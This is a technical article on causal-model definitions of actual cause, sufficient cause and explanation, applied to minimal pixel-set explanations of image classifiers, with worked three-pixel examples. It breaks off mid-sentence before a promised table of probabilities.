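# Minimal pixel-set explanations of image classifier decisions and the choice of reference images

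## An image classifier as a causal model

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "ladybug" or "tumor". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are large functions whose coefficients come from training. Nobody can tell from the coefficients why a picture got its label, and in healthcare the network's owner often keeps them secret. Much of the research on explaining classifiers therefore relies on changing the picture, running the classifier again, and comparing the labels.

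Suppose a network labels a photograph "ladybug" and someone asks why. One common answer is a heat map, which colours each pixel according to its importance score. Another is a set of pixels that is enough on its own to produce the label. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows both answers for the same ladybug, with a pixel set that covers less than 1% of the image. *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy* (Chen, 2024) shows a similar pair for a peacock, where the pixels of the tail are enough but no smaller part of them is.

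Scores from different methods measure different things. LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the classifier's behaviour near the original picture and displays the model's weights. RISE covers random parts of the picture and scores each pixel by averaging the classifier's output over the versions in which that pixel stays visible. Both produce a heat map, but Chockler and colleagues point out that the two maps are not directly comparable, because the methods don't share a definition of an explanation. A feature with a high score may also be neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) found that this was often true of the features ranked highest by LIME and SHAP (which uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for a prediction among the inputs) on tables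 of income and credit data. On two of the three datasets, changing features outside the top three gave more ways to flip the prediction than changing any of the top three.

We can test whether a set of pixels is enough for a classifier to label an image "ladybug" by keeping those pixels, replacing all the others, and checking whether the classifier still returns "ladybug". The result can depend on the replacement values, so "enough" has no definite meaning until we specify them. Causal models provide a language for doing so.

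### Causal models

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) describes a situation by the values of two kinds of variables, exogenous and endogenous. Factors outside the model determine the values of the exogenous variables. Each endogenous variable has a structural equation that computes its value from the other variables.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) illustrates the parts of a causal model with a loan example. An applicant's savings equal 0.3 times income plus an initial deposit. The bank grants the loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. People with savings above 1,000,000 rent a safety deposit box.

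A context is a setting of all the exogenous variables. Here it fixes income and the initial deposit, and the equations determine the other variables. With an income of 20,000 and a deposit of 10,000, savings are 16,000, the bank's sum is 100,000, and the bank refuses the loan.

An intervention sets chosen variables to chosen values. Formally, it deletes the equations for those variables, puts constants in their place and leaves every other equation alone. Three interventions on the same applicant give different results:

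- Set savings to 45,001. The sum becomes 245,005 and the bank grants the loan. Income and deposit stay as they were.
- Set income to 50,000. The equation for savings is still in force, so savings rise to 25,000. The sum is 175,000, which is still too low.
- Give the applicant a safety deposit box. Nothing else changes, and the bank still refuses, even though everyone who rents a box of their own accord gets a loan.

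The last case shows the difference between observing and intervening. When no one intervenes, having a box perfectly predicts getting a loan, but giving applicants boxes does not get them loans. A structural equation runs in one direction, here from savings to the box, so changing the box does not change savings.

A causal model M consists of the exogenous variables U, the endogenous variables V, the possible values of each, and the equations F. The papers on image classifiers consider only acyclic models, in which no variable influences itself through a loop, so a context u determines the values of all the endogenous variables. The expression (M, u) ⊨ [Y ← y]φ means that φ holds in context u after an intervention sets the variables Y to the values y. Adding a probability for each context gives a probabilistic causal model. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*,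 Halpern (2015) used causal models to revise the definition of an actual cause, which is roughly a minimal set of facts whose change would have changed the outcome.

### Two ways to encode a classifier

A trained network is already a set of equations that compute each layer's values from the layer before. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural Network Attributions* that the hidden layers can be removed from the causal model by substituting their equations into one another, which leaves only inputs and outputs. This is also the natural model for someone who cannot look inside the network. The pixels feed a single output variable O, and the literature calls this a model of depth 2.

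Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, follow Mothilal and colleagues in treating pixel values as the endogenous variables. The variable Vᵢ holds the colour and intensity of pixel i, and the equation for the output O is the classifier. The exogenous variables represent whatever produced the image. Chockler and Halpern assume that every combination of pixel values arises in some context, so for practical purposes a context is an image. A probability distribution over contexts then gives the probability of encountering different images.

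Chockler and colleagues build a separate model for each image x they want to explain. Its input variables are bits, one per pixel. A bit of 1 leaves the pixel as it is in x, and a bit of 0 covers it with a masking value fixed beforehand, such as black. The output O is 1 if the classifier gives the resulting image the same label as x, and 0 otherwise. The two most important contexts are u₁, which sets every bit to 1 and yields the original image, and u₀, which sets every bit to 0 and yields a fully covered image.

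| | Pixel-value encoding | Mask encoding |
|---|---|---|
| An input variable holds | the colour and intensity of a pixel | 1 (original pixel) or 0 (masking value) |
| A context amounts to | any image | one partial covering of the image x |
| The output variable holds | the label | 1 if the label matches that of x, otherwise 0 |
| Contexts, for n pixels with k values each | kⁿ | 2ⁿ |

The mask encoding is narrower than the pixel-value encoding. Once x and the masking value are given, every setting of the mask bits describes an image that is also a context in the pixel-value encoding, but most images are not mixtures of x and the masking value. The mask encoding also makes the choice of reference images less visible. With pixel values, anyone testing a pixel set has to specify which images to test it on. With mask bits, the masking value in the equation for O already determines part of that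 choice, so two people can write down the same context u₀ but mean different images. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, relax this restriction by replacing the single value with a masking function, which can fill the covered pixels from another image.

Some questions need both encodings. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, study brain scans that a network has labelled healthy, and look for small changes that would turn the label to "tumor". They use mask bits to find the decisive pixels in scans labelled "tumor". They then move pixels in the healthy scan toward the values found there, and a bit that can only keep a pixel or cover it has no way to express such a change. (Their bits run the other way round, with 1 for a masked pixel, which is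 easy to miss when reading the papers together.)

### Whether pixels cause one another

Neither encoding has arrows between pixels, because both assume that pixels are causally independent. Chockler and Halpern define a set of variables as causally independent if, in every context, setting some of them to any values does not change the others. Income and savings are not causally independent, because a rise in income raises savings. If pixels are causally independent, intervening on an image means overwriting the chosen pixels in the image that the context describes and running the classifier on the result.

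Assuming that no input causes another is a large simplification, as an example from Beckers shows. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and gets the loan. If told that the income and deposit figures suffice, the applicant might spend 20,000 of the savings and then be refused. These two figures guarantee the loan only if nobody changes the savings, whereas savings of 45,001 guarantee it whatever the other variables are. Beckers gives the two kinds of guarantee different names, but they are the same when there are no arrows between the inputs, because the contexts then already cover every combination of the remaining inputs. Beckers considers the assumption false for most systems and thinks accounts that rely on it are correspondingly limited as guides to action.

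Chockler and colleagues argue that, for images, treating pixels as causally independent of one another is accurate as well as convenient. A classifier works on the data rather than on what the data depict, and covering some pixels doesn't change the others. For example, a photograph with a patch of random colour laid over it is still a valid input, and the pixels outside the patch are unchanged. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, but the scene in front of the camera produces that correlation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had already made the same argument, noting that someone can paint over part of a picture without altering the part next to it. A hidden common cause therefore explains the resemblance between neighbouring pixels better than any influence of one on the other.

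Chockler and Halpern take a different view, although Chockler is an author of both papers. They adopt independence because it makes explanations much easier to extract, but they write that in general it "is not true in practice". For example, if one group of pixels shows a cat's ear, a group below it should show an eye. They also describe two coupled pixels, each with its own power supply, wired so that the second goes dark whenever the first is lit. The classifier outputs "active" if either is lit. When both have power, the first is lit and the second is dark. Switching off the first lights the second, so the label stays "active". Covering the first with black in the stored image leaves the second dark, so the label changes. The effect of turning off the first pixel therefore depends on whether the model includes the wiring. Chockler and Halpern add that no current approach seems to handle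 such structure, and they want future work to model it.

The ear and the eye are weak evidence for their position, because the cat accounts for both and painting out the ear in a photograph does not change the eye. The coupled pixels are a better case, since one pixel really does act on the other, but this happens in the display, before the classifier receives anything. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs that someone feeds to the algorithm. The two normally coincide, but an experimenter can set an input to any value without changing the object. To find out how the algorithm responds, one needs to know only that its inputs cause its output, not what causes what in the world. On that reading, the 2026 defence succeeds for questions about what the classifier does with a given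 array of numbers. It does not extend to questions about what would happen if someone altered the object, the camera or the display.

The defence does not cover every classifier. Chockler and colleagues make an exception for models meant to learn causes, including concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can name and then derive the label from them. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) similarly warns that assuming independence is an approximation for tabular and spectral data and may give inaccurate results.

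Some methods do model links between inputs. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) describes a network with extra connections from each input to the inputs it influences, and the network learns the strengths of these connections during training. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from a causal graph over the inputs and traces each input back to its own source of noise. Both methods assume that the inputs have no unobserved common cause. In a photograph of a cat, the cat is such a cause, so neither method seems able to supply what Chockler and Halpern ask for without substantial changes.

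Treating pixels as causally independent does not remove the correlations between them. It allows a ladybug's wing case to be pasted onto any picture, including pictures unlike any in the network's training data. Whether those pictures should count when judging a pixel set is a separate question, which depends on the choice of contexts and their probabilities.

### A classifier with three pixels

For example, suppose an image has three pixels, A, B and C, each either 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the classifier's output O is 1 exactly when A is 1 and B equals C. The causal model has input variables A, B and C, output variable O, and eight contexts, one for each possible image.

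| Image (A B C) | Output |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 |

As before, an intervention pastes new values over some pixels and leaves the others unchanged. In the context 001, setting A to 1 gives the image 101, and the output stays 0.

The image to explain is 111, which the classifier labels 1. If the masking value is black, this table also serves as the mask encoding of 111, because a bit of 1 keeps a pixel white, a bit of 0 makes it black, and the bit string is identical to the image it produces. The references will be a single black image, all eight images, and selections of the eight with different probabilities. For each, the question is which of the facts A = 1, B = 1 and C = 1 are enough for the output 1.

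## Actual causes and sufficient causes

Changing a pixel may change the label, and Halpern's definition of an actual cause covers this effect. Keeping the pixel unchanged may also help to guarantee the label, which is covered by the definition of a sufficient cause. The definition of explanation that Chockler and Halpern apply to image classifiers requires both.

### Actual causes

The simplest test for a cause comes from the law, where a court asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. In a causal model, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if X = x and the outcome both hold, and some other value of X would have prevented the outcome.

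*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* applies the but-for test to a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the forest burns only when both happen, each is a but-for cause. If either one is enough, the forest would still burn without the other, so neither event passes the test even though the fire plainly had causes.

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition extends the test to sets of facts, and lets other facts stay fixed while those change. Let X be a set of variables with values x, and let φ be the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in context u of model M if three conditions hold:

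- AC1. X = x and φ are both true in context u.
- AC2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty) whose values in context u are w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. In words, changing X to x′ while holding W at its actual values prevents the outcome.
- AC3. X is minimal, meaning that no strict subset of X satisfies AC2.

When X is a single variable and W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant facts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

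In the fire where either the lightning or the match would have been enough, the two together are an actual cause, because both would have to change to prevent the fire. Each is "part of a cause". Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under this definition.

### Why some facts have to stay fixed

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. Most people would say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's did not, but Suzy's throw fails the but-for test.

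The standard model has five variables, each 0 or 1. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit the bottle, and BS whether it shatters. The context determines ST and BT, and the other equations are:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit)
- BS = SH ∨ BH

When both throw, SH is 1, BH is 0 and the bottle shatters. If Suzy doesn't throw, SH becomes 0, so BH becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters. But AC2 allows us to hold BH at its actual value of 0. The bottle then stays intact if Suzy doesn't throw, so ST = 1 is an actual cause.

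Billy's throw is different. If BT becomes 0, Suzy's rock still hits, and there is no fact about the actual situation that we could hold fixed to stop the bottle shattering. Billy's throw is not part of a larger cause either. A larger set would have to include Suzy's throw or Suzy's hit, each of which is a cause by itself, so AC3 would reject the set. (Chockler and Halpern's paper misprints Billy's equation as BH = BT ∧ ¬BH, which makes BH depend on itself, and it names BT instead of BH as the variable that stays at 0. Halpern's 2015 paper has both right.)

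This result depends on including the two hits in the model. A model with only ST, BT and BS has the same structure as the fire where either event is enough, so the two throws together are the cause.

The coupled pixels from the previous section have the same structure as the rock-throwing model. ST and BT correspond to the power supplies, SH and BH to the lit pixels, and BS to the label "active". Power to the first pixel is an actual cause of the label, because cutting it while holding the second pixel dark changes the label. Chockler and Halpern note that existing tools would also pick out the first pixel, but only because they ignore the wiring. Overwriting a pixel in a stored image amounts to putting all the other pixels in W.

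If the pixels are causally independent, it makes no difference whether the set held fixed, W, contains all the other pixels, some of them or none, because changing some pixels does not change the others. Beckers proved in 2022 that this holds for independent inputs in general. An actual cause of a label is then a minimal set of pixels that can change the label when they take new values.

The three-pixel classifier outputs 1 for the image 111. Changing A gives 011, changing B gives 101 and changing C gives 110, and the classifier outputs 0 for all three. So A = 1, B = 1 and C = 1 are each an actual cause, and AC3 rules out any larger set.

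The image 001 has output 0, and no single change alters that. Changing A and B together gives 111, and changing A and C together gives 100, both with output 1. Changing B and C gives 010, which still has output 0. The output 0 therefore has two actual causes, {A = 0, B = 0} and {A = 0, C = 1}.

### Sufficient causes

An actual cause doesn't have to guarantee anything. At 111, the fact A = 1 is an actual cause of the output 1, but many images with A = 1 have output 0. For guarantees, Chockler and Halpern take the definition of a sufficient cause from Halpern's 2016 book. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in context u if four conditions hold:

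- SC1. X = x and φ are both true in context u.
- SC2. Some fact in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ in context u. The rest of that actual cause may lie outside X.
- SC3. (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every context u′. Setting X to x produces the outcome whatever the context.
- SC4. X is minimal, meaning that no strict subset of X satisfies SC1, SC2 and SC3.

SC3 is the only condition that involves contexts other than u. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the definition with three arsonists and three contexts, which differ in who drops a match and how many matches it takes to burn the forest down.

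| Context | Matches needed | Who drops one | Actual causes of the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | arsonists 1 and 2 | the two matches together |
| u₂ | 1 | all three | the three matches together |
| u₃ | 2 | arsonists 1 and 3 | each of the two matches separately |

They claim that the matches of arsonists 1 and 2 together are a sufficient cause in u₁ and u₂ but not in u₃. In u₃, SC1 fails because arsonist 2 drops nothing. SC3 holds, since two matches burn the forest in all three contexts. In u₁, SC2 holds because the two matches are an actual cause on their own. In u₂, the actual cause also includes the third match, and SC2 holds only because it allows the actual cause to include an extra fact.

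Chockler and Halpern do not check SC4, which fails with exactly these three contexts. The forest burns in all three without any intervention, so setting arsonist 1's match alone to "dropped" also satisfies SC3. A single match would then be a sufficient cause in u₁, and the pair would not be minimal. Adding a fourth context, in which the forest needs two matches to burn and nobody drops any, fixes the example because one match no longer guarantees a fire but two still do. The size of a sufficient cause in this example therefore depends on which contexts the model contains.

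For the three-pixel classifier at 111, the contexts are all eight images. Starting from the black image 000, setting A and B to 1 gives 110, A and C gives 101, and B and C gives 011. The output is 0 each time, so no pair of pixels satisfies SC3. No single pixel satisfies it either, because any pair containing that pixel would then satisfy it too. Setting all three pixels fixes the whole image and hence the output, so the three together satisfy SC3. They also satisfy SC2, because A = 1 is an actual cause. The only sufficient cause of the output 1 is therefore A = 1, B = 1 and C = 1 together, although each is an actual cause alone.

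At 001 the sizes are partly reversed. A = 0 is a sufficient cause of the output 0 by itself, since no image with A = 0 has output 1. But it is only part of an actual cause, because changing the output also requires a change to B or C. The other sufficient cause is B = 0 with C = 1, since the output is 0 whenever B and C differ.

### When sufficiency and minimality are enough

In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) pointed out that Billy's throw in the rock-throwing story guarantees a shattered bottle in every context, since his rock fails to hit only because Suzy's does. When both throw, Billy's throw therefore satisfies SC1, SC3 and SC4, and only SC2 excludes it. Suzy's throw satisfies all four conditions.

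Checking SC2 means finding an actual cause, which adds a second search to the search for a sufficient set. Chockler and Halpern's Theorem 1 gives conditions that make the second search unnecessary. Let X′ be a set of variables, which for a classifier will be all the pixels, and suppose that:

- (a) the variables in X′ are causally independent;
- (b) every combination of their values arises in some context;
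- (c) X′ includes every variable on which the outcome directly depends;
- (d) some setting of X′ makes the outcome false in context u;
- (e) X is a subset of X′.

Then X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in context u exactly when it satisfies SC1, SC3 and SC4.

For an image classifier, (a) and (b) are Chockler and Halpern's assumptions about pixels and contexts. Conditions (c) and (e) hold because the label depends only on pixels and X consists of pixels. Condition (d) requires only that the classifier give a different label to at least one image.

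The proof starts with the images that have a different label from the original. By (d), there is at least one. Choose one that differs from the original in the fewest pixels, and let Y be the set of pixels where they differ.

Y must share a pixel with X. Otherwise, the chosen image would keep the original values of all the pixels in X. By (b), that image arises in some context, so by SC3 it would have the original label, which contradicts the choice of an image with a different label.

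Y is also an actual cause. Changing it changes the label, so AC2 holds with W empty. Suppose changing a strict subset of Y could also change the label while some other pixels stayed fixed. Since the pixels are independent, fixing the others has no effect, so an image that differs from the original in fewer pixels would also have a different label. This again contradicts the choice, so AC3 holds. X therefore contains a pixel that is part of an actual cause, as SC2 requires.

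The step showing that Y overlaps X works for any set of pixels whose change can alter the label, so every sufficient cause of a label shares a pixel with every actual cause of it. At 001, for example, the sufficient cause B = 0, C = 1 shares B with one actual cause and C with the other.

Theorem 1 can fail when variables depend on one another. Chockler and Halpern give a counterexample with three variables, and its equations match a story that Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader and a follower both shoot a victim. The follower shoots exactly when the leader does, and either shot kills. Chockler and Halpern write A for the follower, B for the leader and C for the death (these are not the three pixels). The equations are A = B and C = A ∨ (¬A ∧ B), which simplifies to C = A ∨ B.

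When both shoot, the follower's shot satisfies SC1, SC3 and SC4 because it happened, it guarantees the death in every context, and it is a single fact. But it fails SC2 because it is not part of an actual cause. Without the follower's shot, the leader's shot still kills. The leader's shot is a but-for cause, because if the leader doesn't shoot, neither does the follower. AC3 therefore rejects any set that contains both shots.

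Assumption (a) fails because an intervention on the leader changes what the follower does, and (b) fails because there is no context in which the follower shoots alone. The proof fails at AC3. Saving the victim by fixing both variables requires stopping both shots. The set of both shots includes the follower's, but it is not minimal because stopping the leader also stops the follower. If the two decided independently, the two shots together would be an actual cause and the follower's shot would satisfy SC2.

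### Differences from the 2005 definition

Researchers still disagree about how to define actual causation. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions the most influential account and describes a continuing cycle of proposals and counterexamples. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) generalises the three conditions of the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to settings without structural equations, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds an explanation method on the same definition.

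The modified definition differs from Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition mainly in allowing W to take only its actual values. The 2005 definition also allowed other values, so one could show that Suzy's throw is a cause by supposing that Billy never threw. It needed a further condition to keep Billy's throw from qualifying in the same way. With X at its actual values, the outcome had to stay the same when any part of W took its supposed values and any of the remaining variables took their actual ones. This condition holds automatically when W keeps its actual values.

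A lamp with three switches shows the effect. Each switch can be set to −1, 0 or 1, and the lamp is on when at least two switches match. The first switch is at 1 and the others are at −1. Under the 2005 definition, the first switch's position is a cause of the lamp being on, because if the second switch were also at 1, moving the first to 0 would turn the lamp off. Under the modified definition, that position is not a cause, or even part of one, which fits the intuition that the lamp is on because the other two switches match.

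Some work on classifiers still uses the older kind of contingency. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, considers four binary features with values 1, 0, 0, 1 and label 0. Changing the second feature alone does not alter the label, and neither does changing the third and fourth together, but changing all three does. Bertossi calls the second feature's value an actual cause, with the other two changes as its contingency. Under the modified definition, the three values together are the cause, provided that changing only some of them does not alter the label, and the second value is only part of that cause.

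The 2005 account of explanation also differs from the later one in that it has no exact counterpart to SC3 and requires some subset of the candidate explanation to be an actual cause, with no facts added from outside. In the arsonist context u₂, each match is a cause by itself under the 2005 definition, so this requirement is easy to meet. Under the modified definition, only the three matches together are a cause, so no pair of matches could be a sufficient cause without the extension in SC2.

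If the pixels are independent, replacing the modified definition of actual cause in SC2 with the 2005 definition would not change the sufficient causes. Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the older definitions. By Theorem 1, such a part exists whenever SC1 and SC3 hold, so SC2 is satisfied under either definition.

### Beckers's alternative

Beckers starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of facts that is sufficient for the outcome. Everything then depends on what "sufficient" means, and Beckers distinguishes three strengths:

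- X = x is weakly sufficient if setting it produces the outcome in every context, provided nobody intervenes on anything else. This is SC3.
- It is directly sufficient if it produces the outcome whatever values all the other variables take.
- It is strongly sufficient if it fixes the values of a set of variables N that includes the outcome, whatever values the variables outside N take. N can be thought of as the route from cause to outcome, which has to remain free of interference.

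Suzy's throw is strongly sufficient for the shattering, with N consisting of Suzy's hit and the shattering. As long as nobody interferes with Suzy's rock in flight, the bottle breaks. Billy's throw is only weakly sufficient, because it does not determine whose rock hits, or whether the bottle breaks if someone interferes with both hits. A definition of sufficient cause that used strong sufficiency in place of SC3 would therefore exclude Billy's throw without relying on SC2.

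Beckers recommends a definition of causation that combines strong sufficiency with a contrast. X = x is a cause if, together with some other actual facts, it is strongly sufficient for the outcome through some N, and some alternative value of X would not be sufficient through N or any part of it. The full definition also requires X to be minimal. The two accounts then disagree about the follower in the gang.

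| Fact | Satisfies SC3 | Part of an actual cause (modified definition) | Strongly sufficient | Cause for Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Billy's throw | yes | no | no | no |
| Leader's shot | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Follower's shot | yes | no | yes | yes |

Rosenberg and Glymour found it morally intolerable that only the leader should count as a cause of the death, and Beckers's definition avoids that result. If SC2 used Beckers's notion of cause, Chockler and Halpern's example would no longer be a counterexample. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) derives a newer definition in a different way and reports that its verdicts are almost identical to those of the 2021 and 2022 definitions.

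The rival account changes very little when pixels are independent. Weak and direct sufficiency are equivalent in this case, and Beckers proved in 2022 that strong sufficiency is equivalent to them too, so all three select the same pixel sets. Beckers also proved that, in this case, a fact is an actual cause in Beckers's sense exactly when it belongs to some minimal sufficient set.

Under the modified definition, a pixel is part of an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal sufficient set. Suppose a pixel p belongs to a minimal sufficient set S. The rest of S is not sufficient, so some image agrees with the original on the rest of S but has a different label. Among the pixels where the two images differ, take a minimal set that can change the label. This set must contain p, because S is sufficient and the images agree on the rest of S. So p is part of an actual cause. A similar argument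 proves the converse.

The 2021 paper reports one case with independent inputs where the two definitions disagree. Five people on a ranch vote 0 or 1. If the first two agree, their vote decides. If the last four agree and the first disagrees, the first vote decides. Otherwise the majority wins. In this case the first two vote 1 and the other three vote 0, so the outcome is 1. Beckers writes that only the first two votes are causes under the recommended definition, whereas all five are causes under the modified one. But the first vote and the three 0 votes also guarantee the outcome 1, whatever the second person votes, and dropping any of these four votes removes the guarantee. The three 0 votes are therefore also causes under the recommended definition, so the two definitions agree.

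These equivalences, like Theorem 1, require every combination of pixel values to arise in some context. If B and C matched in every context of the three-pixel model, A = 1 alone would satisfy SC3 but would not be directly sufficient, because someone could still set B and C to different values.

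## Explanation relative to a set of contexts, and partial explanation

A sufficient cause has to produce the outcome in every context of the model. For the three-pixel classifier at 111, only the whole image met this condition. The condition is even harder to meet for a real photograph, because the chosen pixels would have to keep the label "ladybug" when pasted onto any possible picture, including pure noise. Halpern's definition of explanation, from the 2016 book, replaces "every context" with a set of contexts K that we choose.

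### The definition

X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if four conditions hold:

- EX1(a). In every context in K where X = x and φ are both true, some fact in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ. The rest of that cause may lie outside X.
- EX1(b). (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every context u′ in K.
- EX2. X is minimal, meaning that no strict subset of X satisfies both parts of EX1.
- EX3. X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K.

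EX1(a) is SC2 and EX1(b) is SC3, each limited to K. K therefore determines where we check for causes, which images we paste the pixels into, and where we look for an example of the explanation. But when we check whether A = 1 is part of an actual cause in some context, we can give the pixels any values, even if the resulting image is not in K.

Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, applies the definition to a forest where lightning may or may not strike and a match may or may not be dropped, which gives four contexts. If either event is enough for a fire, each is an explanation relative to all four contexts. If the fire needs both, only the two together are an explanation. Actual causes follow the reverse pattern in the earlier fire example. If the fire needs both but K contains only the two contexts with lightning, the match alone is an explanation.

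The three-pixel classifier is just as sensitive to K. Here are the explanations of the output 1 for the image 111:

| K | Explanations |
|---|---|
| all eight images | A, B and C together |
| the four images where B equals C | A alone |
| the four images where A is 1 | B and C together |
| the image 111 only | A alone, B alone, C alone |

In the second row, setting A to 1 always gives the output 1, because B and C match in every image in K. In the third row, A is already 1, so only B and C need to match. In the last row, EX1(b) holds for any set of pixels, even the empty set, but EX1(a) excludes the empty set because it contains no fact that could be part of a cause.

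*Causes and Explanations* and later work in the same tradition treat K as the set of contexts that a person considers possible. *Causality Without Causal Models* adds an optional condition, EX4, for explanations that are informative to that person. An explanation meets this condition, and is called nontrivial, if φ is true and X = x is false in some context in K. In the second row, A = 1 is trivial because anyone who knows the classifier can infer it from the output. In the third row, B = 1 and C = 1 together are nontrivial because the image 100 also has output 1.

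For image classifiers, K is better understood as a collection of test images than as the set of contexts the questioner considers possible. Someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph "ladybug" has usually seen the photograph, so on the second reading K would contain only that image, and almost any relevant pixel would count as an explanation.

Theorem 1 removed the need to check for causes when a pixel set is sufficient in every context. Chockler and Halpern write that, under the same assumptions, we can drop EX1(a) too. This is correct if K contains all images, but can fail for a smaller K. An example is the output 0 at the image 000, with K consisting of 000 and 111. Setting any one pixel to 0 gives the output 0 in both contexts, so A = 0, B = 0 and C = 0 each satisfy EX1(b). But the only actual cause at 000 is A = 0, because changing A gives 100, which has output 1, while changing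 B, C or both leaves the output at 0. EX1(a) therefore excludes B = 0 and C = 0. The proof of Theorem 1 would have excluded them using the image 100, which is not in K.

### Partial explanations

Under EX1, one unusual context in K disqualifies an explanation that works everywhere else. *Causes and Explanations* had already offered a weaker notion, partial explanation, with an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Victoria is tanned and has been to the Canary Islands. The trip does not fully explain her tan, because it may have been cloudy there and the tan may have come from a tanning salon. If the probability that the islands were sunny is 0.9, given the tan and the trip, then the trip is a partial explanation with goodness 0.9. This probability is conditional on both the trip and the tan, so it does not measure how likely such a trip is to produce a tan.

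Halpern's later definition has a second number for that. It requires a probability for each context in K. X = x is a partial explanation of φ with goodness (α, β) relative to K if:

- Pr(some fact in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ | X = x and φ) ≥ α;
- Pr([X ← x]φ) ≥ β;
- no strict subset of X reaches both thresholds;
- X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K.

For an image classifier, α sets a minimum for how often the chosen pixels matter to the label, among pictures that already contain those pixels and have that label. To find the probability that β limits, we repeatedly draw a picture from K, whether or not it contains the chosen pixels, paste those pixels over it, run the classifier and record how often the label appears. So β refers to the probability of the label after an intervention, which can be very different from the proportion of pictures with the label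 among those that already contain the pixels.

For the three-pixel classifier at 111, let K contain all eight images with equal probability. The two probabilities are then:

| Pixels set to 1 | Images with these pixels and output 1 | Probability that they matter | Probability of output 1 after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 111 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 111 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 111 | 1 | 0.25 |
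| A and B | 111 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 111 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 111 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 111 | 1 | 1 |

Setting A to 1 leaves B and C unchanged, and they match in half of the images. Setting B and C to 1 makes them match, but A is 1 in only half of the images. Setting B alone to 1 makes the output 1 only if A and C are also 1.

Suppose we require α = 1 and β = 0.5. A alone qualifies. B and C together also qualify, because neither reaches 0.5 without the other. A together with B or C reaches the thresholds but is not minimal, because A reaches them alone. If we raise β to 0.51, neither A alone nor B and C together qualify, and only the whole image does.

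Lowering β can disqualify a set too. At β = 0.25, each pixel qualifies alone, so B and C together are no longer minimal. This threshold is too low to be very useful, because two of the eight images have output 1 without any intervention.

The explanations A = 1 and B = C = 1 both have goodness (1, 0.5). Under another criterion that Halpern gives, the better explanation is the one that is more probable given the outcome. Both images with output 1 have A = 1, but only one has B = C = 1, so A = 1 is preferable. But A = 1 has probability 1 given this output because the output implies it, so the criterion favours the explanation that is trivial under EX4.

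### The version by Mothilal and colleagues

Mothilal and colleagues introduced these definitions to research on machine-learning explanations and presented their version as Halpern's. Chockler and Halpern identify three differences:

- Some subset of the explanation must itself be an actual cause. Halpern allows the cause to include facts from outside the explanation.
- The facts held fixed while testing for a cause can take any values. Halpern requires their actual values.
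- K always contains every image. Halpern allows any set of contexts.

The last criticism is only partly fair. Mothilal and colleagues define an explanation "relative to a set of contexts" and note that different attribution methods amount to different choices of that set. For example, they interpret LIME as estimating sufficiency over random samples near the original input. But their sufficiency condition is meant to hold in all possible contexts.

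An election shows the effect of the other two differences. Three voters, A, B and C, each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. (Three pixels and a classifier that outputs 1 if any of them is lit would work equally well.) Under Halpern's definition, A's vote is an explanation of the victory relative to all eight contexts. It guarantees the victory, and in every context where A votes, it is part of an actual cause, namely all the votes cast.

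Chockler and Halpern argue that, for Mothilal and colleagues, only the three votes together are an explanation. When everyone votes, the candidate loses only if all three votes change, so neither A's vote nor any pair of votes contains a cause. This reasoning requires causes to be but-for causes, or at least requires the other votes to stay at their actual values. But the definition Mothilal and colleagues print lets us suppose that B and C abstained, in which case A's vote decides the election. Under that definition, A's vote is a cause in every context where A votes, and an explanation by itself.

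If all eight contexts are equally likely, the three ways of counting causes give these probabilities for the first threshold:

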